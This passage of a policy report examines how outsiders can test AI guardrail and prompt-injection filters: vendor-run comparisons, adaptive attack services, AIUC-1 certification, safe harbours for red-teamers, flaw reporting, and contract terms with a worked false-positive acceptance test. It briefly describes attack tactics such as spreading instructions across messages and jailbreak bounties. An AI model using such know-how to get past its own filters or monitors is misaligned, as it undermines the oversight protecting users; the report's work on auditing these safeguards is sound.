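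The established antivirus laboratories, such as AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, do not appear to have published a comparative test of guardrail products, but they have useful experience with the conflicts involved in such testing. Laboratories and vendors both belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose standard requires testers to tell vendors about a public test and give them a chance to comment. Given that chance, CrowdStrike might have caught the wrong setting in NSS Labs' test of its product before publication. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a small online directory of 17 products, still marked its entries for Amazon, Microsoft and F5 "Lab: pending" on 20 November.

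Mindgard sells tests to the guardrail's buyer instead of its vendor. Its GuardBuster service, launched on 28 May (Mindgard, 2026), attacks a guardrail in the customer's own environment. According to Mindgard's *GuardBuster* product page, this includes the models, tools, permissions and data that the guardrail protects. The tests could show a bank how the guardrail works with the bank's own settings, which is what the bank cares about most. The bank also has good reason to want an honest answer before it renews a contract.

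GuardBuster's attackers change their approach when an attack fails, for example by spreading instructions over several messages. The test therefore measures how hard the guardrail is to defeat rather than the share of attacks it misses. An attacker with enough attempts may eventually beat a filter that stops 99% of ordinary attacks. The launch announcement doesn't mention tests with harmless messages, so a customer would need to ask for those.

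The public may learn little from GuardBuster because Mindgard's standard software licence treats results as confidential. Mindgard also has two commercial reasons to find faults. Guardrail failures make Mindgard's testing look necessary, and the company advertises its own runtime protection for AI systems, which may compete with the products it tests.

### What a certificate attests

An auditor can check that a safeguard exists without measuring how often it fails. If a standard requires a bank to screen messages for prompt injection, the auditor might confirm that the filter was on all year, that only authorised staff could change its settings, and that someone reviewed its alerts. A filter could pass all these checks and still miss half of all attacks.

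SOC 2 reports, which many software buyers ask for, are mostly of this kind. A licensed accountant assesses the controls over a company's information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" also covers whether they operated as intended over a period. Neither normally includes a filter's error rates. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the criteria, is revising them and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

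AIUC-1 goes further because it includes attacks on the product. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. Its 50 or more requirements cover six areas, including security, safety and reliability. An accredited auditor reviews the product's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

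In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly retests (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot and expects a full launch in early 2027.

For products that change without notice, quarterly retests are better than an annual audit, but they still leave long gaps. Check Point updates its guardrails daily, so it could make about 90 updates between retests.

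Even a successful retest doesn't give a buyer a filter's error rate. The certificate covers the whole agent, including any filter, and the model may refuse most attacks without the filter's help. A bank that bought the same filter for a weaker model could get much worse results. The tests also concentrate on attacks, so an agent could pass even if its filter blocked far too many harmless requests from customers.

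Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the more than 5,000 test scenarios are variations on a smaller number of techniques. If the scenarios were independent and an agent passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate on attacks of that kind below about 0.06%. Because they are not independent, a perfect score doesn't justify such a precise claim. Mindgard also found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test.

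AIUC-1 certification may involve more testing in some areas than in others. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society areas. Mindgard, which sells tests that companies can use to prepare for AIUC-1, says attack tests are compulsory for safety. Both could be right if some safety requirements call for attack tests and others only for documents. A buyer interested in harmful-content filtering should therefore ask which tests AIUC ran.

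The public sees much less than this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, which covers an AI sales coach, explains that certification involves quarterly attacks and annual audits. The same explanation applies to every certified product, so nobody can use it to compare two of them.

### Who pays the certifier?

Zeltser identifies several conflicts of interest in the AIUC-1 certification standard. The company that wants the certificate chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The company also decides which agent to certify, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". It could certify a version with few tools and sell one with many more, and a careless buyer might not notice.

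AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified products could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

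The reply is reasonable but incomplete. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not the insurer that pays the claims. It earns commission on the policies and may earn more if losses are low, so a bad certificate would cost AIUC less than the insurer. Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to worry about false positives, because a customer whose harmless question gets blocked rarely files a claim.

SOC 2 has similar problems despite its much longer history. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) warns that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. RISCPoint sells compliance services and benefits from doubts about cheaper competitors. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, also has a commercial interest, since Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits. But Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) concedes that customers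 can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and argues that assessors must be free to report bad findings.

The table applies the three questions about independence to each kind of test.

| Test | Who pays | Who chooses what to test | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI's comparison | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| TrueFoundry's comparison | TrueFoundry, which offers the filters through its gateway | TrueFoundry | TrueFoundry |
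| NSS Labs' guardrail programme | Not announced | NSS Labs, within the features each vendor documents | Probably NSS Labs, but it has not announced rules on withdrawal |
| GuardBuster | The buyer | The buyer and Mindgard | The buyer and Mindgard, subject to their contract |
| AIUC-1 | The company that wants the certificate | The company chooses the agent, and AIUC the attacks | AIUC issues the certificate, and the company normally decides who sees the report |

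DKnownAI's comparison meets none of the criteria. TrueFoundry's is strictly independent of the filters' vendors, but TrueFoundry has a stake in their commercial success. Even when GuardBuster is independent of the vendor, other buyers may learn nothing from it.

A benchmark's owner can also restrict publication, even if it has no product in the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests AI models with more than 24,000 prompts per language. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results other than the official ones. A university that used AILuminate's practice test to compare a model with and without a filter therefore could not publish the difference. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of any other benchmark.

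These rules stop a company from running the practice test twenty times and advertising the best score, but they also stop outsiders from checking whether the official grades hold elsewhere. Requiring clear labels on unofficial results and publication of every run would prevent most of this abuse, and MLCommons already requires such labels for internal use.

### What vendors can do better than outsiders

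A vendor would be negligent not to test its own filter. It can test every update before customers receive it, while an outsider's results may be out of date by the time they appear. The vendor also faces no rate limits, can measure errors at every threshold and can check its training data for contamination.

A vendor that tests a rival's product loses most of these advantages, because it has the same black-box access as anyone else. But it has a strong motive to look for weaknesses, and often more money than a university. If Amazon used its contractual right to test DKnownAI Guard in return, readers would have two tests with opposite biases, and any finding that appeared in both would be fairly credible.

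Readers can also give more weight to results that embarrass the company publishing them. Li and colleagues' admission that their own filter flagged almost 10% of the harmless items is more convincing than their claim that it ranked first. They could have removed the largest doubt about the ranking by asking outsiders to label the 1,018 items, which would take one person less than six hours at 20 seconds an item.

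## What would give outside evaluators access and legal protection?

Outsiders could test a filter at much less risk if its vendor promised not to sue them or close their accounts. Researchers have published sample wording for such a promise, and several AI companies have adopted parts of it, mostly for their AI models or for security research. Few of these promises clearly cover someone who measures the error rates of a filter sold as a separate product. Official schemes in the EU and the United States have the same gap, so a university that audits Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails still depends largely on the vendor's ordinary terms.

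### A promise not to sue or suspend

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or account suspension. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drafted one for generative AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Klyman and colleagues.

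The legal half of the proposal protects anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's published rules for testers. The company promises to treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law and not to sue researchers for bypassing digital locks. It also waives any terms that forbid the research, which for a filter would include a clause restricting benchmarking. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

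A company that has promised not to sue can still close an account, so the technical half covers account suspensions. The company promises not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests, to offer a transparent appeals process, and to restore accounts it penalised for good-faith work. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from attackers. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, which would let the company trace any misuse. Or the company could keep its usual checks and have an independent reviewer examine suspensions afterwards.

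In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed and avoid harming its users. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across someone's private data, such as a real caller's details revealed by the bank's chatbot during an attack, they stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

The 90-day rule makes sense for an attack that still works, but it shouldn't apply to error rates. Otherwise, a vendor could withhold a high error rate for three months, update the filter in the meantime, and then dismiss the result as out of date.

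The most important condition for Longpre and colleagues is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power at the time, so a researcher who had just published a result that embarrassed either company would have been relying on that company's goodwill.

No company can promise protection from prosecution, so a vendor's safe harbour would not help someone who tested an image filter on child abuse images, for example. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments deal with such cases.

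The proposal came with a review of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney), none of which offered comprehensive protection. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts, and left out jailbreaks and hate speech. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process for suspended users.

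The researchers also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were. The review is almost three years old and covered AI models, so it is only indirect evidence of how filter vendors treat testers now.

### Reporting what a test finds

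A tester who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for handling such reports. The proposal includes a standard form, template legal language, rewards for testers and a central office that passes reports on.

Suppose the university team finds that a filter wrongly flags 60 of 500 harmless messages that mention a religion, but only 10 of 500 similar messages that don't. On the form, the team would identify the filter and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often a flaw appears, here the two rates of 12% and 2%. For a filter, this is the most useful entry on the form, because every filter gets some messages wrong and the vendor learns very little from a report of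 a single mistake.

Under the model legal language, a company would not take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that she broke its rules for testers. She wouldn't have to prove her good faith first. Companies would also accept anonymous reports and answer questions about them, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow.

Many companies already pay bounties to people who find security flaws, and the proposal would extend them to flaws in safety and trustworthiness. Bounties are good for collecting attacks that work, but they don't produce an error rate, because people who try to beat a filter and fail have nothing to submit. They also attract more interest in missed attacks than in false alarms. A vendor could correct this by paying for reports of harmless messages that its filter blocks.

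The central office, which the proposal calls a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone affected. An attack that gets past one filter may also get past others, so a researcher who tells only one vendor may leave other vendors' customers exposed. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played this role in software security since 1988. It normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. A similar deadline would keep a filter vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. However, a working attack is more likely to leak if a dozen companies receive it before any of them has a fix.

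### What companies have promised so far

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic research related to model safety" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. An academic could reasonably argue that OpenAI's moderation service is itself a model, so testing it is covered, but a commercial testing firm would have a weaker argument.

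AWS comes closer to protecting people who test Bedrock Guardrails, a filter it sells. For security research on its services, it has adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, written by HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms. Adopters promise not to sue over good-faith security research and waive any terms that conflict with that research. The text uses the US Justice Department's definition of such research, so it probably covers a search for prompt injections that the filter misses but may not cover a test for bias.

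The waiver might also help with AWS's rule that a published test must include everything needed to repeat it. A tester could argue that the rule conflicts with responsible research when following it would mean publishing working attacks. AWS could reply that the rule sets a condition on publication and doesn't restrict the research.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a second text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers against third-party claims. It covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A machine-learning filter is an AI system, so a vendor could probably cover its filter by adopting the text unchanged. No specialist filter vendor appears to have made a public commitment that clearly covers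 tests of error rates.

Bounty programmes differ on whether they cover jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics against its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its own models. However, Anthropic chose the participants and doesn't sell the filters separately. Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and most other problems with a model's output.

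A promise from the filter's vendor may not be enough when several companies are involved. In the bank's chatbot, an attack that gets past the filter reaches a model from another company. That company has promised the testers nothing and could suspend the bank's account. The testers would need permission from both companies to test the whole system.

A promise can also disappear when a vendor is sold, as Lakera was to Check Point, because any new owner can replace the previous owner's policy. A vendor could reassure testers by promising that any policy change will apply only to research that starts after the change.

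### What EU rules offer

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the strongest promise of access for outside evaluators that large AI companies have accepted. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

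The code forbids a company from retaliating legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings, if they respect privacy, avoid disruption and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. It also can't train its models on the evaluators' test inputs without their permission, a restriction that would solve one of the hardest problems in auditing a hosted filter.

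Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the code, and all four offer filters. But the code only protects people who evaluate a model. If Google uses a filter to protect its own model, evaluators can test the two together, but the code doesn't cover a test of Model Armor, Google's filter product, as sold to a bank. The companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher they haven't accepted gets no protection. Still, they have agreed to these terms for their most valuable products and would struggle to explain why the same terms are unworkable for a filter.

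Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study a systemic risk or the measures against it. The duty falls on the platform, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it does not cover moderation services sold through an API.

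Evaluators may be able to get data on a vendor's filter indirectly, from a platform that uses it. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, researchers can request data on content-moderation systems, and the platform's records could show how the filter performs on real posts. The platform could object that the data would reveal trade secrets. The largest platforms also build many of their own filters, and their results may be a poor guide to the products that banks buy for chatbots.

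### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable, or frontier, models. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

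The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

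Microsoft and Amazon, which sell two of the most widely available filters, did not sign. Google did, but its auditor assesses the controls on its frontier models. The auditor may well examine a filter as one of those controls. Nothing in the four layers requires an error rate for Model Armor or gives a university the right to test it.

An auditor hired under the accord would also be "second-party" in Longpre and Appel's terms, because she works under a contract with the company. They reserve "third-party" for people with no such contract. A second-party auditor can see much more than an outsider, including training data, but the contract may determine what she can publish.

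Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, says the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside checks on the assessors' work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The criticism may be right, but both firms would benefit from rules that kept cheaper competitors out.

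### US assessment bills

US state and federal lawmakers have proposed using outside auditors to assess the risks of advanced AI models (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*). Under some proposals, private bodies called independent verification organisations would certify models against particular claims or requirements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, covers independent verification in its title on frontier AI. A filter that only classifies messages would probably not count as frontier AI.

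In some of these proposals, the safe harbour protects the company instead of the tester. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against certain injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. It would not have protected researchers who discovered failures in those models.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found published audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.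 A law on filters could fail similarly if it applied only to products that "substantially" decide what to block, because a vendor could say its filter returns a score and the customer decides.

### Four designs compared

The proposals differ mainly in who has to agree before an outsider can test a filter. The table applies each design to filters.

| Design | What an auditor would gain | What could still stop the audit |
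|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Protection from lawsuits and suspension by that vendor, possibly within weeks | The vendor declines to promise, or later withdraws |
| Statutory safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits by every vendor, even one whose contract bans tests | The vendor refuses to give her an account |
| Accredited assessors | Access to training data, scores and old versions, under confidentiality | The vendor limits the scope or the report |
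| Public testing body | Hidden test sets and published results for named products | The government cuts the budget or keeps the results secret |

A voluntary promise is the quickest option to arrange because a vendor needs nobody else's agreement. If the vendor breaks it, a court might still enforce the promise if a researcher had relied on it, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat breaking a public promise as deception. However, vendors with good filters have the most reason to sign, so those with weak filters may not. If most vendors adopted the same text, buyers could ask the others why they had not.

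A statute could protect evaluators from vendors that refuse to offer legal protection voluntarily. The US Congress could extend the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which already voids some bans on reviews, to protect organisations and to cover testing as well as publication. The law would need to define good-faith research to include testing for false alarms and bias, which the Justice Department's policy leaves out. These protections wouldn't oblige a vendor to sell its product to a critic. A law could also require vendors to give researchers accounts on the same terms as customers, but that would be a bigger intervention and harder to pass.

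An accredited assessor with confidential access could check the training data for overlap with a test set, which an outsider cannot do. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, already requires competence and impartiality, and an accreditation body could apply it to laboratories that test filters. But someone has to specify the test first. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains very difficult to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors intend. Filters are easier to evaluate than most AI systems because an error rate is a clear quantity once people agree on the labels, though reaching that agreement is the main difficulty.

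The US government has shown how a public testing body could work. In 2019 its standards institute, NIST, published results for 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. The developers submitted their software, and NIST ran it on its own computers with millions of government photographs. NIST named the products in its report and found that many produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A similar test of filters would let buyers compare products on data that vendors hadn't seen.

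Amazon did not take part in that test, and its face-recognition service ran only in the cloud. Hosted filters would pose the same difficulty, because either the vendor would have to give NIST a copy that runs without the vendor's servers, or NIST would have to send the vendor its secret test items. The EU code's ban on training with evaluators' inputs would make sending the items safer, but NIST would still have to trust the vendor to obey it.

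A government body may also keep its work secret. In August the White House declined to publish the framework it uses to review new AI models, which a policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) called "baffling". In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Governments may have good reasons to keep tests for weapons knowledge secret, but those reasons hardly apply to publishing the share of harmless banking messages that a filter blocks.

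### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbour?

A vendor could object that it can't tell a researcher who sends 2,000 attacks from a criminal who does the same. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour gives nobody a licence in advance. In a dispute, a tester has to show that she followed the rules, which a criminal who sold an attack or used it on a bank could not do.

This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because a company that relaxes its checks for people who say they are researchers may give an attacker months to practice undisturbed. Vetting by a university would reduce that risk, and so would a cap on the number of protected messages. With a cap of 100,000, a team could run the 30,000-message test of a 0.01% false positive rate and still send thousands of attacks. A study of which words raise a score, like the one by Hartmann and colleagues, would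 need special permission for its million queries.

The danger also depends on what the tester receives. A filter tested on its own returns verdicts or scores, but a model tested with its filter attached may return working instructions for a weapon. A vendor could therefore offer broad protection for tests of the filter alone and reserve the stricter checks for tests of the whole system.

### Dependence on vendors

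Even an unpaid assessor may avoid offending a vendor whose cooperation it needs. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that losing official relationships with AI developers would be a setback for the group but not a threat to its existence. Such a loss would be a much greater threat to an assessor with no other source of work.

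The role companies give outsiders also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists "supplementation" as one function of outside assessors, meaning that they add expertise or staff to a developer's own tests. This work is useful, but the people who do it are more like temporary employees than auditors.

Accreditation rules can require assessors to disclose their commercial ties, as Desai suggests, but disclosure wouldn't remove the incentive to please a client. It would help more if the vendor paid into a common fund and the accreditation body chose the assessor, so that the assessor couldn't lose the next contract over a harsh report. Independent researchers with a safe harbour could also check the results by repeating the parts of a test that need only black-box access and reporting any large differences.

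### Cost and researchers without an institution

Desai worries that assessments could become too expensive for small developers. A startup with one filter might have to pay the same fee as Microsoft. An assessor could charge less for a basic test of error rates and require a full examination only for widely used products. Public money is another option. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to support outside assessment of general-purpose AI through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing capacity.

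A safe harbour costs much less, but someone at the vendor has to read the reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their bounty programme after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. A filter vendor could have the same problem. The standard form would help if the vendor required an error rate and a reproducible test set, since both take more effort to invent than a vague complaint. Paying no bounty would also deter people who send junk reports hoping for a reward.

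Vetting unfairly favours evaluators with institutional backing, money or connections. Article 40 requires an affiliation with a research organisation, and an accredited laboratory needs staff and money. Longpre and colleagues report a widespread impression among researchers that connections at OpenAI make it easier to get into its access programmes. Vetting can exclude people like the artist in one of their examples, who helped to show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

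They would base protection on conduct, so anyone who follows the rules would qualify, whether or not a university employs her. A vendor could combine this with vetting by giving all of them protection from lawsuits and an ordinary account, and reserving higher limits and confidential data for people approved by an outside body. An unaffiliated tester could then measure a filter's error rates and publish them, though she couldn't check the training data.

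## What can buyers require before and after purchase?

A company about to buy a filter can ask for a test, a maximum error rate and permission to publish the results, and the vendor has a reason to agree because it wants the sale. An outside researcher usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. In October 2026 the US government gave itself a contractual right to test many of the AI systems it buys, but the main US, EU and British purchasing rules still don't require an independent test of a filter.

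A vendor's written consent removes most of a tester's legal risk under both the contract and computer-crime law. But a filter vendor can't consent on behalf of the company that supplies the model, and no contract can make it lawful to hold images of child abuse. The buyer also has access to settings and traffic that an outsider lacks. It has the most bargaining power just before signing or renewing the contract.

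### Terms to negotiate

A negotiated right to test must take precedence over the vendor's standard terms, or a benchmarking ban in those terms could override it. Mindgard's licence bans benchmarking of its testing software, but the order form prevails over the standard terms if they conflict (section 12.1), so a sentence in the order form could permit a test. An email from a salesperson probably couldn't, because both sides have to sign any change (12.8). The customer also agrees that it is not relying on any statement outside the contract (12.10). If a filter vendor used that wording, a promise of 98% accuracy made in a sales meeting would give the buyer very little protection.

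The contract should let the buyer appoint an outside tester. Otherwise the bank from the earlier examples might have to do all the testing itself, as it would under Google Cloud's standard terms. The vendor could fairly exclude its competitors, but a right to reject any tester would let it choose its own examiner. The contract should also allow attack prompts and bar the vendor from suspending the account over them or training on the test messages.

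The contract should give permission to publish in a separate sentence. The bank could offer the vendor 15 days to comment and a longer delay before publishing attacks that still work, but no veto. It should also check the contract's terms on feedback. Under section 12.3 of Mindgard's licence, a customer's suggestions about the product become Mindgard's confidential information. If a filter vendor had the same clause, a bank that sent the vendor a list of wrongly blocked messages might not be free to share that list with another bank.

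An error rate in a contract is of little use without a remedy. Mindgard warrants for 90 days that its software will match its specifications. If it doesn't, and Mindgard can't fix it within 30 days, the customer may end the contract and get a partial refund. But the warranty covers whichever version of the specifications is current, and it lapses if the customer breaks the benchmarking ban. A customer could therefore lose the warranty by running a benchmark to prove a defect.

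A bank buying a filter would do better to require a fixed level of performance for the whole contract, such as a false positive rate of at most 1% on its own customers' messages at a stated threshold. It could withhold payment until the filter passes a test. If the filter failed later, the vendor would have a month to fix it. After that, the vendor would owe the bank a discount and, if the problem continued, would have to let it end the contract and get a refund.

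The buyer also needs records and some control over updates. A useful log records each verdict with its score, the filter's version, the settings and the time. Without one, the bank may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model refused a customer's request. Logging customers' messages creates a privacy risk, so the bank might keep the verdicts for years but the messages for only weeks.

Version pinning lets a customer stay on a dated version until it chooses to move. However, a pinned filter doesn't receive updates that address new attacks. A reasonable compromise is to pin the version against ordinary updates but let the vendor make emergency security fixes immediately and notify the customer as soon as possible afterwards.

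The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. When a bank buys technology that supports "critical or important" functions, the contract must give the bank, or someone it appoints, rights of access, inspection and audit. A chatbot that helps customers make payments might support such a function, but one that answers questions about opening hours probably doesn't. Vendors that serve European banks therefore already have audit terms that other customers can ask to see.

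### A worked acceptance test

A product must pass an acceptance test before the buyer is bound to accept or pay for it. Suppose the contract allows a false positive rate of up to 1%, and the filter blocks 12 of 2,000 harmless messages. The observed rate is 0.6%, so the vendor requests payment.

The bank has tested only a sample, and the true rate could be higher. The Wilson method gives a more reliable confidence interval than the standard formula when errors are rare. If *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of messages and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then the limits are

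(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *r* = 0.006 and *n* = 2,000, the interval runs from 0.34% to 1.05%. That range includes rates both below and above the contract's 1% limit, so these results don't yet establish whether the filter complies.

The vendor could object to the method, and here the choice of method decides whether the product passes. It would pass under the standard formula, which gives an upper limit of 0.94%, or with a one-sided Wilson limit at 95% confidence, which is 0.96%. Someone could honestly use any of these methods, so the contract has to name the formula and the confidence level, or simply state the maximum number of false alarms allowed for a pass.

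The table uses the two-sided Wilson interval and requires its upper limit to be below 1%.

| Harmless messages | Most false alarms for a pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% | If it is 0.6% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11 | 98% | 46% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 27 | Over 99.9% | 77% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 80 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 2% |

A filter with a true rate of 0.6% is well within the limit but would fail the 2,000-message test more than half the time. A vendor that expects to be near the limit therefore has reason to want a larger test. Labelling 10,000 messages at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours.

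The contract also has to specify which side has the burden of proof. In a test of 2,000 messages, 11 or fewer false alarms show compliance, 29 or more show a breach, and 12 to 28 are inconclusive. It makes sense to require the vendor to prove compliance before the bank pays. Once the filter is in use, it seems fairer that the bank must prove a breach to demand a refund.

The parties could agree in advance that a filter with 12 false alarms, as in the example, gets one further test on 4,000 fresh messages, which it passes with 27 or fewer false alarms. The second test roughly doubles the risk of accepting a filter whose true false-alarm rate is 1%, from 2% to 4%. The bank shouldn't keep adding messages after that.

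The vendor may also dispute the labels. If it persuades the bank that one of the 12 blocked messages was harmful, the count falls to 11 of 1,999 and the filter passes. Two people should therefore label the messages before anyone runs the filter, with a third to settle disagreements.

A filter that never blocks anything would pass this test, so the contract also needs a minimum catch rate, measured on attacks at the same settings. Conversely, a filter that blocks everything scores 100% on a test made up only of attacks, as the software company Red Hat points out in its September 2026 guide to testing guardrails. The guide's example uses both attacks and harmless prompts. A simple filter that looks for fixed patterns of text caught 17% of the attacks and wrongly blocked about 3% of the harmless prompts. A small classifier caught 82% and wrongly blocked 2.3%, in a run that took less than three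 minutes on a laptop. That 2.3% is well above the bank's limit, although the prompts came from public datasets and not a bank's traffic.

### Retesting after updates

The bank should save the verdict on every message in the acceptance test. When the vendor updates the filter, the bank can send the same messages again and see which verdicts changed.

Suppose the updated filter blocks 20 of the 2,000 harmless messages instead of 12. If the bank compares only the totals, it sees a rise of 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.55, which could be chance. But suppose the individual verdicts show that the new version blocks nine messages the old one allowed and allows one the old one blocked. If each of those ten changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the filter has very probably become stricter with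 this kind of message.

This still doesn't prove a breach, because 20 false alarms is below the 29 needed. A contract that mentions only the 1% limit would give the bank no grounds to act. The contract could also let the bank stay on the old version until the vendor has explained or fixed any update that makes the filter measurably worse.

The bank can hold back some of its original messages for later tests and add new ones each time, in case the vendor has trained on the old messages despite promising not to. The bank should also retest after changing its own settings.

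Sending 2,000 harmless messages and 2,000 attacks costs less than $2 at the prices given earlier, so even a daily retest would cost about $550 a year at Microsoft's price. Daily tests would produce some false alarms, about seven a year if the product were updated every day and each harmless update had a 2% chance of looking like a bad one. The bank should therefore confirm any bad result on fresh messages before it demands a remedy.

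Mindgard's licence renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends. A bank whose filter contract has a similar clause should finish retesting the filter before the notice deadline, while it can still threaten not to renew.

### US rules on buying AI

According to a Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025 for federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, which replaced those of the previous administration. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system review it. This review isn't an outside audit. High-impact AI is broadly AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, and a filter on an information chatbot would often not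 qualify. M-25-22 encourages agencies to provide for testing and monitoring in their contracts.

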